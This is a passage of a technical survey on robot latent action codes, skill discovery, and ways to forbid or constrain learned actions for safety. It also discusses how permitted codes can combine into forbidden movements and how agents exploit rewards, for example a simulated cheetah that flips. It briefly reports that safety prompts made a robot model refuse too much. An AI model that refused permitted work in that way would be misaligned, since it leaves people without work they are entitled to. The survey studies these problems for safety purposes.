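The choice of decoder mattered too. In a separate test with unfamiliar objects, the same policy on the same robot scored 51.8 with the decoder trained on human movement and 32.7 with the one trained on robot movement. A developer who replaces a decoder should therefore expect to check the codes again, even if the robot stays the same.

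### One set of codes for many hands

*DexLatentWorld* (Mohan, Huang and Potamias, 2026) learned codes from three-dimensional points on the hand, the object and the table, so the codes do not depend on the camera's viewpoint. The researchers started with recordings of people handling objects and computed how each of eight robot hands would make the same movement. They then used a loss that made the codes for the same moment more similar across hands.

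One study tested transfer by inferring codes from one hand's movement and having the forward model predict the scene with another hand, including three hands not seen in training. The errors were broadly similar to those for predictions on the same hand and far below the 49.5 mm from predicting no movement. A linear probe trained on the codes identified which of eleven robot hands a code came from 26.6% of the time, compared with 85.3% using the model's features of the scene and 9.1% by guessing. This is better evidence about body identity than the 100% from the two-robot study, because every hand here made the same movements, so the probe could not identify the hand from the task.

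Both results still concern computed motion. The object's path came from the human recording, so the data shows the robot hand carrying the cup even when it would have dropped it in reality. Mohan and colleagues list faulty contact from this procedure as a limitation.

The researchers also tested a real robot with a hand that the model had not trained on. A planner searched for a sequence of codes whose predicted result matched a goal position, and ordinary geometry converted the predicted hand movement into joint commands. The robot succeeded in 43 of 50 closed-loop trials. Pushing a tissue box worked every time, and lifting a cup worked seven times in ten. This is the strongest real-robot result for an unfamiliar body among these studies. However, the researchers set each goal by manually arranging the robot beforehand. They also say the system's lack of touch and force sensing limits how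 steady its grip is.

### Telling a usable action from a lookalike

In all these experiments, codes transferred directly from one body to another only in a model's predictions. On the real robots, a policy or planner chose what to do.

| Study | Direct swap of a code between bodies | What the robot executed |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | in generated video | proposals from another policy, which the model ranked |
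| Liu and colleagues, *WLA³* | in generated video | commands generated alongside codes |
| Alvarez and colleagues | none | codes from a policy trained on two robots |
| Hausdörfer and colleagues | in a predicted image | commands conditioned on predicted codes |
| Park and colleagues | none | codes from a policy trained on human and robot movement |
| Mohan and colleagues | in predicted point motion | movements found by searching over codes |

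In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) notes that a latent action code can capture a visible motion that no robot can carry out. A hand, a gripper and a wheeled robot may produce similar changes on screen but need different control. Kim recommends testing such models with direct interventions on objects and with held-out action substitutions, which change the action to check whether the outcome changes as predicted.

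Kim doesn't spell out a procedure for codes, but one follows fairly naturally. Take a group of clips that share a code and a label, such as "the cup moves left". In some of them a hand pushes the cup, and in others the hand merely rests on a cup that a moving tray carries along. The clips look alike, and the label fits them all. Now place a robot in scenes that were not in the training data, override the policy's choice with this code, and record what happens to the cup. Do the same with other codes, and compute for each body

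control = (share of runs with the code in which the cup moves left) − (share with other codes)

Suppose the cup moves left in 18 of 20 runs with the code and in 1 of 20 with other codes. Control, the difference between those two rates, is 0.85, and this robot can use the code. If the rates on a robot with shorter fingers are 3 of 20 and 1 of 20, control is 0.10, and on that robot the code only labels clips that look alike. The starting scenes need to vary, because Ki and colleagues found that even one simulated arm often couldn't reproduce a code from a second position.

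### The same label on a different hand

Suppose a reviewer labels a latent code "close the hand" because it goes with closing fingers in every human clip where it appears. The reviewer tests it on a robot with a soft rubber hand whose motors stop pushing at 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram, and runs it a hundred times on cups, fruit and a colleague's finger without harm. The developer then fits a decoder for a second robot with a steel gripper. This robot's labelled recordings all come from lifting metal parts, so the decoder learns to translate the same code as "close fully, at 200 newtons". On this robot, the code would crush the cup and injure the finger.

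The label is accurate on both machines, but the reviewer's approval depended on the rubber hand, and the codebook doesn't record that. If the forward model learned from clips of careful people, it wouldn't reveal the difference either, because it would predict a hand closing gently around a cup on both machines.

A ban on a code can also fail to transfer to a new body. Forbidding "close the hand" on the steel gripper removes its main way of squeezing things. A five-fingered hand under the same ban can still squeeze an object by pressing it against the palm with its thumb, using another code that a reviewer may have labelled "move the thumb" and allowed. So a developer who puts the codes on a new body has to test both the approved and the forbidden ones there, and again when the decoder changes.

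Testing every code this way is a lot of work for any codebook larger than Genie's. At twenty one-minute runs per code, LAPA's would take about 1,365 hours for each robot body. In the studies, direction of travel and choice of object carried over from people fairly well, but grasping was the most common failure on Hausdörfer and colleagues' real arm, and the data did not record force. The codes that close fingers, let go or press on something should therefore be tested first.

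## Skill discovery: naming and ruling out behaviours an agent finds by itself

A code learned from video needs a decoder before it can move a robot, and each new decoder needs its own checks. Skill discovery, an older branch of reinforcement learning, needs no decoder because its policy outputs real commands directly. The agent practises with its own controls, with no outside task, until it has a set of distinct behaviours. At the start of each practice run it receives a random skill code, z, and it learns a policy π(a | s, z) that chooses a command a from the present state s and the code. A supervisor still has to find out what behaviour each code produces and whether anyone wants it.

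A discovered skill is a kind of option, which *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines as a policy that an agent follows over a period of time, responding to what happens along the way. "Walk to the door" could be an option, while a single motor command is an ordinary action. A supervisor who approves a skill therefore approves a whole course of behaviour, which may vary with the agent's starting point.

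### Rewarding an agent for being recognisable

The best-known method is DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Diversity is All You Need*. A second network, the discriminator, receives the agent's state and guesses which code the agent was given. The agent earns more when the guess is right, so it learns behaviours that reveal its code. Its objective is

I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S) = H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z]

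Here S is the state, A the action and Z the code. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. On the right-hand side, H[Z] is as large as possible because every code is equally likely to be drawn. H[Z | S] is small when the state reveals the code. H[A | S, Z] is large when each skill acts as randomly as it can. This randomness pushes skills apart, because a skill that visits the same states as another is hard to recognise. It also means that the same code won't produce exactly the same movement twice.

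The learning algorithm takes care of the randomness, and the rest becomes a reward at every step:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true code, and p(z) is the chance of drawing that code. With two codes, p(z) is 0.5, and the reward depends on q(z | s) as follows.

| Probability given to the true code | Reward |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
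| 90% | 0.59 |
| 50% (a guess) | 0 |
| 10% | −1.61 |

Suppose a robot bends one knee to 10 degrees under the first code and to 11 degrees under the second. If its sensors are precise enough, the discriminator can identify the code without error, and the robot earns a reward of 0.69 at every step, the most that any pair of skills can earn. A robot that walked to opposite ends of the room would earn the same reward.

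Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that a slight difference in states can distinguish two skills that are not meaningfully different, and they relied on the random actions to counter this. Their simulated four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk in curves. But Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) found in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that a version of DIAYN with continuous codes learned only to hold different poses on the spot.

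As with Genie's codebook, training doesn't determine which code gets which behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues worked out that an ideal pair of skills on a square grid divides the grid in half. A top and bottom split scores the same as a left and right split, and swapping the halves between the two codes doesn't change the score. In their experiments, though, the skills changed little between training runs.

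DIAYN distinguishes skills by states rather than actions, because an outside observer can't tell how hard an arm grips a cup that doesn't move. Like codes learned from video, it can therefore fail to separate behaviours that differ only in force, but with DIAYN a supervisor can check the recorded commands.

The reward does not favour useful or safe behaviours. A simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, and also to do flips and fall over. A skill that makes the cheetah fall over earns a good reward if no other skill does the same.

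The discriminator can help with naming. Given a recording of some behaviour, it can score every code by how likely that code was to produce the recorded states, and the code with the highest score is the closest match. Eysenbach and colleagues used this method to imitate an expert cheetah. The imitation worked for standing upright, flipping and landing on the face, but failed for a handstand. A supervisor could use the same method to find the code for a dangerous movement. But the method returns a best match even when no skill fits, so someone would have to run the code and watch.

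### Rewarding distance

Park, Choi and colleagues addressed the problem of tiny differences with a reward for travelling far. In their method, LSD, a network φ turns each state into a point, and the code z is a direction:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

The reward is high when the step from s to s′ moves φ in the direction z. The constraint stops φ from raising the reward just by outputting larger numbers, because a large change in φ must come from a large change in the real state. When the rewards are summed over a run, the middle terms cancel and leave (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)) · z, where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last. An agent that only waves a leg back and forth therefore earns almost nothing in total.

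Straight-line distance between camera images means little, because a change of lighting alters every pixel. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead measures distance as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another, so the constraint only requires that states one step apart lie no more than 1 apart in φ. METRA was the first method of this kind to find varied ways of moving for a simulated quadruped and humanoid from images alone.

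These codes are easier to name than DIAYN's because each one is a direction. To send the agent to a goal g, an engineer picks the z that points from φ(s) to φ(g). The direction doesn't specify how the agent travels, though, and rolling covers ground as well as running does. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) found in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* that a cheetah trained with METRA flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. A reviewer could correctly label one of its codes "moves left" even if the cheetah went left by rolling.

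### Showing and telling the agent what to avoid

DoDont, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Do's and Don'ts*, learns what people want from videos. In most of the experiments, a person supplies four videos of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted behaviour, with no record of the commands. A classifier learns to give each pair of neighbouring frames a score p between 0 and 1, where a high score means that the pair resembles the wanted videos. The score then multiplies METRA's reward:

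r = p(s, s′) × (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

If running scores 0.95 and rolling scores 0.05, the same progress earns 19 times as much reward by running. After training with running videos as the "do" examples and rolling or flipping videos as the "don't" examples, a cheetah and a quadruped mostly ran. The videos showed running in only a few directions, but the quadruped learned to run in all directions. One video of each kind was enough for it to learn to run. A version that only encouraged the wanted behaviour, without "don't" videos, failed to learn it properly.

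Kim and colleagues checked the skills with hand-written measures of running, flipping and rolling, and by looking at the movements. Yang and colleagues later retested DoDont on a simulated cheetah that learned from images, and the cheetah still flipped in more than 35% of episodes. They traced this to the classifier, which had learned to tell normal postures from flipped ones partly by the colour of the ground. The ground is coloured in these simulations so that the agent can work out where it is. The classifier then gave high scores to bad postures it had not seen in training. Eight videos are easy to collect, but with so few, a classifier can readily learn the wrong cue. Kim and colleagues also note that their videos came from the same simulation as the agent, and that such videos are hard to get for a real robot.

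Yang and colleagues' method, FoG, uses a sentence instead of videos. When the state is a list of measurements, a person describes the problem to ChatGPT or Claude, which writes a scoring rule. For the cheetah, the rule gave a score of 0 when the angle of the front tip passed 1.57 radians (90 degrees) and 1 otherwise. When the state is an image, CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, compares the frame with "agent flips over" and "agent stands normally", and the score is 1 if the second description fits better. FoG multiplies METRA's reward by this score, as in DoDont.

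The written rule is more useful for oversight, because a person can read it before training starts and see that it covers only flipping. CLIP can only be tested on examples. It was good enough for the cheetah, where FoG flipped least among the methods that learned to move around, while covering about as much ground as METRA and DoDont. Three other methods in the comparison rarely flipped because they barely moved, so a low rate of unsafe behaviour is a good result only if the agent is still active.

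Both methods make unsafe skills rarer without ruling them out. FoG gives a flip no reward, but no penalty either. If every step of progress earned the same reward, a cheetah that spent 2 steps in every 100 upside down would lose only 2% of its reward. Yang and colleagues say the scores aren't guaranteed to be appropriate, and point out that scoring one state at a time may miss a problem in how a movement unfolds. When they randomly reversed scores during training to imitate a worse judge, the cheetah flipped more often.

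Hazardous places were easier to rule out than hazardous movements. Both studies marked one side of a simulated floor as dangerous, and in both, a hand-written rule that assigned 1 to the safe side and 0 to the other worked best. If an engineer can specify exactly where a robot must not go, there is little reason to use a model to predict it.

### Asking people to compare and to name

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, give the example of a humanoid that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. The water arrives, so a check on the final state would pass it. Their method, HaSD, asks a person to compare two stretches of behaviour and pick the better one. A network r̂ learns a score for each step so that

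P(first preferred) = exp(Σ r̂ over first) / (exp(Σ r̂ over first) + exp(Σ r̂ over second))

If the first stretch totals 2 and the second totals 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. The agent's reward is α × r̂ plus the distance reward from LSD, where α sets the weight given to the preferences.

In most of the experiments, a program supplied the preferences based on a hidden reward. In one test, an agent in a round room with four hazardous areas had to use the skills it had discovered to reach 1,000 random goals, with no information about the hazards.

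| Method | What it learned from | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | no human input | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| LSD | no human input | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | preferences and distance together | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL+PbRL | preferences first, then variety | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD reduced the safety cost by 44% compared with LSD and reached almost as many goals. The preferences made unsafe behaviour less common, but the agent still entered hazardous areas. The method that put preferences first was safer but much less useful. HaSD's advantage depended on the number of comparisons, and with only 40 it was no better aligned than LSD.

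A second version of HaSD trains one policy for a range of α values, so that a user can choose the balance when the agent runs. With α at zero, the skills ignored the hazards, much as LSD's did. Being able to change α is convenient for testing, but the finished policy still contains the unsafe skills, which a user can activate by setting α to zero.

In the only test with real people, the researchers themselves made 1,400 comparisons in an hour, about one every 2.6 seconds. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and then used it in place of a person. The results were similar to those with simulated preferences, though noisier. This shows that labels are quick to collect in a simple two-dimensional room, where a person can judge a path at a glance. Judging a robot that handles glassware would take longer.

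From a comparison, the agent can learn which behaviour is better, but not what either behaviour is. In April 2026 the same researchers presented SRSD, which collects labels instead (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*). A person watches a short stretch of behaviour and labels it with a category, such as "running", or marks it "irrelevant". A network learns to predict these labels. Part of the skill code then becomes a switch with one position per category, and the agent gets more reward when the network's prediction matches the category selected by the switch. A supervisor can therefore set the switch to "running" and expect the agent to run. Of these methods, SRSD comes closest to building names into the code. The rest of the code is still a list of unnamed numbers that determine which kind of running the agent does.

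Names also make better use of a person's time than comparisons when there are many categories. If half of all stretches are irrelevant and the rest are spread evenly over four categories, a label is informative half the time. A comparison about one chosen category is informative only about 11% of the time, because one of the two stretches has to belong to that category and the other must not. With 16 categories, comparisons are informative 3% of the time and labels still 50%. In a simulated room with 2 to 16 target sectors, SRSD kept covering all of them, while HaSD got noticeably worse from four sectors up.

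Most of SRSD's labels were simulated too. In the test with real labels, the researchers gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, and the agent learned much the same skills as it had from simulated ones. The simulated labels disagreed with the human ones 30% of the time, often because the agent had stopped just outside a target area and only the human accepted this as close enough. Such disagreements are harmless in an empty room, but they would matter if the label were "stays clear of the stairs".

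SRSD lowers the reward for irrelevant behaviour without forbidding it, and a category can include behaviours that another developer would want to rule out. For example, SRSD's cheetah and hopper learned backflips as wanted skills, while DoDont and FoG treated flipping as damage to avoid. *COLLIE* (2026) also uses a small number of human labels to guide discovery, with the stated aim of avoiding hazardous exploration.

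### Putting a limit on the agent while it practises

The methods so far ran in simulation, where a fall costs nothing. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, had a real four-legged robot, a Unitree A1, learn skills over five hours. A person defines which states are safe, which here meant staying upright, and a cost c(s) that is zero or less in safe states and positive in all others. A network called a safety critic estimates the total future cost of following a skill:

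C(s, z) = expected sum of γⁱ c(sₜ₊ᵢ), with the constraint C(s, z) ≤ 0

The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later costs count for less. During training, a weight between 0 and 1 rises when the constraint is violated. As it nears 1, the other goals drop out of the objective, leaving only the safety cost. High reward therefore can't make up for exceeding the limit, whereas it can when safety is just one term in a sum.

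The method, URSA, also keeps a store of 4,096 skills to practise and never adds a skill from an unsafe state. This gives only limited protection, for three reasons. The robot draws new skills from the neighbourhood of stored ones, so a drawn skill may not be safe itself. The critic is a learned estimate, and it improves only as the robot meets costly states. The constraint limits total cost, so safe steps can offset a fall. If a safe step cost −1 and a fall cost +10, a skill that made the robot fall once every 100 steps would average about −0.9 and still satisfy the constraint. An engineer could fix this last problem by giving safe states a cost of exactly zero.

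Grillotti and colleagues identify the hand-written safe states as something to improve, since a fixed list can't cover changing surroundings. A person also had to carry the robot back whenever it left the practice area. With a joint or a leg disabled, the robot tried its varied skills until it found one that worked, and it did better than all the comparison methods in 3 of 5 real tests and 5 of 9 simulated ones. Supervisors also have reason to be careful after damage, because a skill that was safe on four working legs may not be safe on three.

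URSA's most useful idea for naming skills is to define each one as the average of chosen measurements over time. If the four measurements record whether each foot is on the ground, the code (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) means that the left feet are down 80% of the time and the right feet 30%, which may be a limp. In another experiment the two measurements were forward speed and turning speed, so the code could be read directly as a command. The researchers tested this by requesting a grid of speeds, and found that the error grew as the requested speeds moved away from zero. When a network chose the measurements instead, the codes were two numbers with no obvious meaning.

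Another way to give a code a clear job is to have it control one chosen variable, such as the position of a box. An earlier method, DUSDi, rewards skills when the chosen variable shows which skill ran and penalises them when other variables do. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) points out that this penalty doesn't explicitly minimise side effects. If every skill knocks over the same vase on its way to the box, the broken vase doesn't help identify which skill ran, so the penalty is zero. A supervisor could therefore have an accurate name for each code even though they all break the vase.

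### Can people tell what a skill does?

There is little direct evidence on whether naming an agent's skills helps people predict its behaviour. The closest study is *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021), in which an algorithm worked out what a game-playing agent could do and wrote descriptions of those capabilities. The researchers explained the rules of a Zelda-like game to two groups of people. One group got the descriptions and the other got the agent's low-level actions, and everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the agent's behaviour. People with the descriptions found it easier to analyse and predict what the agent would do. This supports describing behaviour at the level of skills, but the agent was a planner, and its capabilities came with written descriptions, which skill codes lack.

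The best human check of a skill-discovery method is a small one by Yang and colleagues. Ten people watched videos of two simulated humanoids, one trained with FoG and one with METRA, and picked the one that looked more "twisted". They picked FoG's 90% of the time. In a second test, with the humanoid held upright by a string, they judged FoG's humanoid to be closer to running 70% of the time. People could see that the instruction had an effect, but they were comparing two agents side by side and were not asked to predict what a single code would do next.

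A better test would use the format of the game study. People would watch a few clips of what one code does from different starting positions, then see a new starting position and choose which of five clips shows what the code will do from there. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The starting positions should include some the agent rarely practised from, because a skill is most likely not to match its name there.

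## Forbidding a code: what a ban in the learned vocabulary catches and misses

Once people can describe what an agent's codes do, they can try to forbid some of them. The simplest way is to set a code's probability to zero before the latent policy makes each choice, and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. This needs no retraining.

No published experiment appears to have banned a code in a model that learned its codes from video, so the case for a ban rests on arithmetic and on results from related methods. The closest method is SAFE-Dict, introduced in *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026). It uses a learned dictionary of concepts to change a robot model's internal state just before the model decodes an action. The paper compares it with a safety instruction in the prompt, which only partly reduced unsafe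 behaviour and often made the robot refuse too much or do its tasks worse, especially in long interactive settings. Banning a code risks the same over-blocking.

### Forty harmful steps in a thousand

In an invented example, a robot takes 10,000 steps, and its policy picks code 5, "close the gripper", for 1,000 of them. In 40 of those steps, the gripper closes on someone's fingers. Another 4 harmful steps happen under code 2, which moves the arm sideways and sometimes knocks a glass off the table. Banning code 5 stops 40 of the 44 harmful steps, or 91%. It also stops 960 harmless steps, or 24 for each harmful one. These figures assume that whatever the robot does instead is harmless.

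The ban is crude because the harm depends on where the fingers are, which the code doesn't record. A conditional ban also takes the scene into account. Suppose a sensor detects a hand near the gripper in 60 of the 1,000 steps, including 38 of the 40 harmful ones.

| Rule | Harmful steps stopped, of 44 | Harmless steps blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Never use code 5 | 40 | 960 |
| Don't use code 5 when a hand is near | 38 | 22 |

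The conditional ban is much better, but the improvement comes from the sensor. An engineer could use that sensor to block the motor command that closes the gripper whenever a hand is near, without knowing what code 5 means.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, uses the term action masking for bans that depend on the current state. When the list of actions is finite, the software checks each one in that state and lets the agent choose only from those that pass. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, notes that such methods protect only as far as the rules, the interface and the specification are accurate. With latent actions, the interface is learned, so it can be inaccurate too.

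A learned estimate could replace the check. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) does this for language models. It forbids any next token whose estimated value falls below a threshold c, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. In return, it can put a limit on the probability of intervening unnecessarily. The same rule for codes would be

π_c(z | o) ∝ π(z | o) if V(o, z) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

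where V estimates how safe it is to execute code z in the scene o. Training V would take examples of harm, which someone would have to find and label.

A perfectly stable code would still need the condition. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026), which is about language agents, requires any two action sequences that share a code to have nearly the same effect after any history h:

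T(h ∘ a) ≈ T(h ∘ a′) for all a and a′ in z

A code that always closes the gripper with the same speed and force meets this requirement, but it still injures someone whose finger is between the jaws.

### How harm gets past a ban

A robot can combine permitted codes to make a forbidden movement. On a flat table with codes for eight directions, a robot that may not move left can move forward-left and then back-left, ending up where two steps left would have taken it. To prevent this, a supervisor would have to judge sequences of codes. Eight codes make 64 pairs and 512 triples, while LAPA's 4,096 codes make almost 17 million pairs. Tang and colleagues trained ALAM to make the code for a whole movement equal the sum of the codes for its parts, which would make sequences easier to judge.

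Whether an agent finds these detours probably depends on its training. If its most likely code is banned, a policy that only imitates video takes the next most likely one, which may or may not lead to the same harm. Reinforcement learning with the ban in place strengthens any detour that earns reward.

Commands with the same visible outcome share a code, so one code can cover both a safe and a dangerous command. Ki and colleagues prove that the best policy over codes matches the best policy over commands if, among other conditions, the reward depends only on the states before and after the action. A penalty for pressing too hard breaks that condition when a gentle press and a hard press look the same, and a supervisor who can only allow or forbid codes must then treat both presses alike.

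With continuous codes, a ban covers a region of values, and any code inside that region has to be replaced. Moving the code to the nearest permitted value can cause problems. *CS-Pi* (2026), which constrains robot policies that generate actions from noise, explains that an action corrected this way may be one the policy would rarely choose, and can be jerky or irrelevant to the task. CS-Pi adds some noise back to the corrected action and lets the policy finish generating from there, so that the result is both safe and plausible.

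Unusual codes are also riskier to decode. In a simulated maze, Ki and colleagues weakened the term that kept one policy close to the recorded behaviour. As the policy's codes moved further from the recorded ones, the robot's movements matched the codes less well, and the robot succeeded far less often. A correction that pushes a policy into unfamiliar codes could have a similar effect.

Retraining can renumber the codebook, so that a ban on one code applies to a different movement without any warning. If the numbering were random, a ban on code 5 in an eight-entry codebook would still cover the original movement only one time in eight. It would be safer to record the ban as a set of video clips of the forbidden movement. After each retraining, an engineer could run the new inverse model on the clips and ban the codes it outputs. The engineer would also have to check whether those codes cover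 harmless movements.

Refitting the decoder causes a similar problem even when the codebook stays the same. Suppose code 3 turns the wrist, and the new labelled recordings come from an operator who always closes the gripper while turning it. The refitted decoder may translate code 3 as "turn and close", so the gripper closes even though code 5 is still banned. Reviewers therefore have to retest the codes after a refit, as they do for a new robot body. Software could also store an identifier of the codebook and decoder with each ban, and keep the robot from starting if either has changed.

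### Where a ban would work best

A ban on codes is most promising when the codebook is small and the code is the decoder's only input. Genie has eight codes, so software can check every option at every step, and the policy can control the motors only through those codes. A ban also barely limits the robot's work when the banned code has no legitimate use in its job.

Timing is another advantage, because the policy picks a code before the decoder produces a command, which leaves time to check the code and preview it with the forward model. *LEASH* (2026), a set of safety checks for robots directed by an AI planner, shows why the time between check and action matters. It reviews each skill before the skill starts, but letting go of an object may have become unsafe by the time the robot reaches that step. LEASH therefore rechecks operations such as opening the gripper and pouring just before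 they run. A LAPA code covers about 0.6 seconds of robot video, so less can change after the check than during a whole skill.

The most attractive possibility is a rule that several robots share. "No closing code while a hand is near" could apply to arms with different joints, while a rule on joint commands must be rewritten for each arm. But a shared rule works only if codes keep their meaning across bodies, and the tests between human and robot video gave only weak evidence that they do.

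### Building a vocabulary of permitted actions

Instead of deleting bad options from a finished vocabulary, engineers can train a generator that turns every option into a permitted action. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2024), in *FlowPG*, did this for simulated robots and a bike-sharing scheme. The codes here come from known commands and a written rule, so no video is involved. For a simulated cheetah, the rule limits the total of torque times joint speed:

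|v₁w₁| + … + |v₆w₆| ≤ 20

where v is the torque on a joint and w its speed. The researchers first collected a million permitted actions with an efficient sampling method. Random guessing would have been slow, because only 4.7% of guesses satisfied this rule. They then trained a normalizing flow, a network that works in both directions, to map points in a box to permitted actions in the present state. The policy picks a point in the box, and the flow turns it into a command.

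The researchers used 100,000 random points to measure what share of the flow's outputs were permitted. Because the flow is reversible, they could also measure what share of the permitted actions it can produce.

| Task | Outputs that are permitted | Permitted actions it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 99.98% | 97.85% |
| Cheetah | 97.25% | 78.01% |
| Hopper | 87.89% | 81.61% |
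| Walker | 86.58% | 83.58% |
| Bike sharing | 85.56% | 82.35% |

In bike sharing, about one output in seven breaks the rule. FlowPG corrects these with a projection step that finds the nearest permitted action, and this step provides the hard guarantee. The flow makes corrections rarer, and training was two to three times faster than with the best earlier method. The cheetah's generator can't produce about a fifth of the permitted actions (last column), and these could include an emergency stop.

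Later methods avoid the need for a million samples. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the flow on signals that an action broke a rule, and can learn those signals from the environment. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) uses an ordinary policy instead of a generator. The policy proposes actions, the software rejects forbidden ones, and training encourages the policy to stay near the permitted set.

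Rejecting invalid actions guarantees that the agent never takes one, provided the check is correct. Chen, Karunasena and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, used rejection to allocate emergency vehicles, where a program can check an allocation but the rule is hard to write as a formula. Their agent draws a batch of allocations, discards the invalid ones and picks from the rest. It never broke a constraint, and it checked about 64 options at a time, while action masking checked all 1,000.

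Their method becomes slow when few actions are valid. If 4% of proposals pass, a batch of 64 contains no valid one about 7% of the time. If 0.1% pass, this happens 94% of the time. The researchers also enforced constraints only where the agent observes the full state, because otherwise it is unclear which constraint applies. A robot with a camera usually can't observe the full state, since the hand it should avoid may be behind a box.

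For simple limits, a generator can satisfy the rule by construction. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, work with robot models that turn noise into a movement through a series of small updates. Each update d starts from a point x inside the limits, and the software shortens it if it would cross one:

x_next = x + min(1, α) × d

where α is the fraction of d that reaches the nearest limit. If the limit is 10 cm, x is 8 cm and the update is 5 cm, then α is 0.4 and the update stops exactly at 10 cm. If the starting noise is inside the limits, every later point is too. Unlike a filter such as a control barrier function that corrects the finished command, this step is also active during training, so the model learns to work within the limits.

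All executed steps in the tests stayed within the limits. With fixed position limits, average success over four tasks rose from 75.25% to 80.25% for one robot model and fell from 83.25% to 82.00% for another. The guarantee covers only convex sets, in which a straight line between two permitted points never leaves the set. Position and speed limits usually form convex sets, but the space around a wine glass does not, because a straight line from one side to the other can pass through the glass.

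### Staying near the recorded data

Other methods keep actions close to recorded ones when nobody has written down the permitted set. They belong to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset without practising. Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020), in *PLAS*, train an encoder and decoder to compress recorded commands into codes, given the state. A policy then chooses codes, with each number limited to between −2 and 2, the range in which the decoder has learned to produce likely commands. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies a similar hand-set limit to a policy that chooses among skills, to keep it from exploiting skills unlike those in its data.

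PLAS makes the robot likely to do what the people or machines in the dataset did. Zhou and colleagues introduced it to prevent errors in estimating the value of unfamiliar actions, and don't claim that it makes the robot safe. If the dataset contained 40 crushed fingers, PLAS would not prevent the robot from closing on a finger, because that action would be familiar.

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds cost labels that mark harmful steps. The decoder learns mostly from low-cost actions, and a second network searches for high-reward codes within a narrow range around zero. The average total cost stayed below the limit on all 28 simulated driving and movement tasks. A more cautious version that ignores reward exceeded the limit on one task.

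They also prove a limit on how far the expected total cost V_c can exceed the allowed cost κ:

V_c − κ ≤ 2C / (1 − γ)² × (√(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2))

C is the highest cost of a single step, γ is the discount on future costs, and ε₁ and ε₂ measure how much the learned policy and the best policy differ from the safe one. With C = 1, γ = 0.99 and both differences at 0.01, the theorem's bound on the excess is 2,828. The discounted total can't exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound is uninformative until both differences fall to about 0.00001. The experimental results are much better evidence than the theorem. Both concern average cost, so neither rules out a single serious accident.

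Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, make the restriction depend on the state. Their method, FOCAL, estimates a hazard value V_h, which is about −1 when no violation is in reach and above 0 when one seems unavoidable. It then draws codes from a bell curve of width

σ(s) = −V_h(s), kept between a small minimum and 1

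At V_h = −0.9 the robot chooses from nearly the full range, and at −0.2 from a fifth of it. FOCAL then filters the resulting actions with its learned estimates, and it met the cost limit on every task. This is a conditional ban in a space of codes, and it depends entirely on the hazard estimate, so the range stays wide if the estimate misses a hand.

These four methods use codes that compress commands. Latent action models instead infer codes from transitions, and for such codes Ki and colleagues prove a narrower result. If the policy uses only codes that appear in the data for its current state, it earns the same reward through codes as it would with real commands. The proof assumes a deterministic world, a single outcome for each pair of state and code, and an ideal decoder that receives the state. The decoder in their working system receives only the code, so the proof doesn't cover it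 exactly.

| Approach | What it ensures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| FlowPG's generator alone | most actions are permitted | a written rule and samples |
| Rejection | every executed action passes the check | a correct check and the full state |
| ActSafeGuard | every step stays within the limits | convex limits for each state |
| PLAS | actions resemble the data | recorded commands |
| Koirala and colleagues' method | low average cost in tests | cost labels |
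| FOCAL | low average cost in tests | cost labels and a good hazard estimate |

### Could any rule on the codes work?

When a ban performs badly, the supervisor may have chosen the wrong rule, or the codes may lack the information that any rule would need. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, published a way to tell these apart in October 2026. They tested it on language models, where a controller decides whether to ask for clarification, decline or assist. The controller's input is a few of the model's internal features, each either on or off, which a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses activations using few active features) extracts. The audit compares four average losses:

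| Loss | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| R_full | the best choice with the full state |
| R_Z | the best possible rule using only the features |
| R_D | the best rule of a limited type, such as a linear one |
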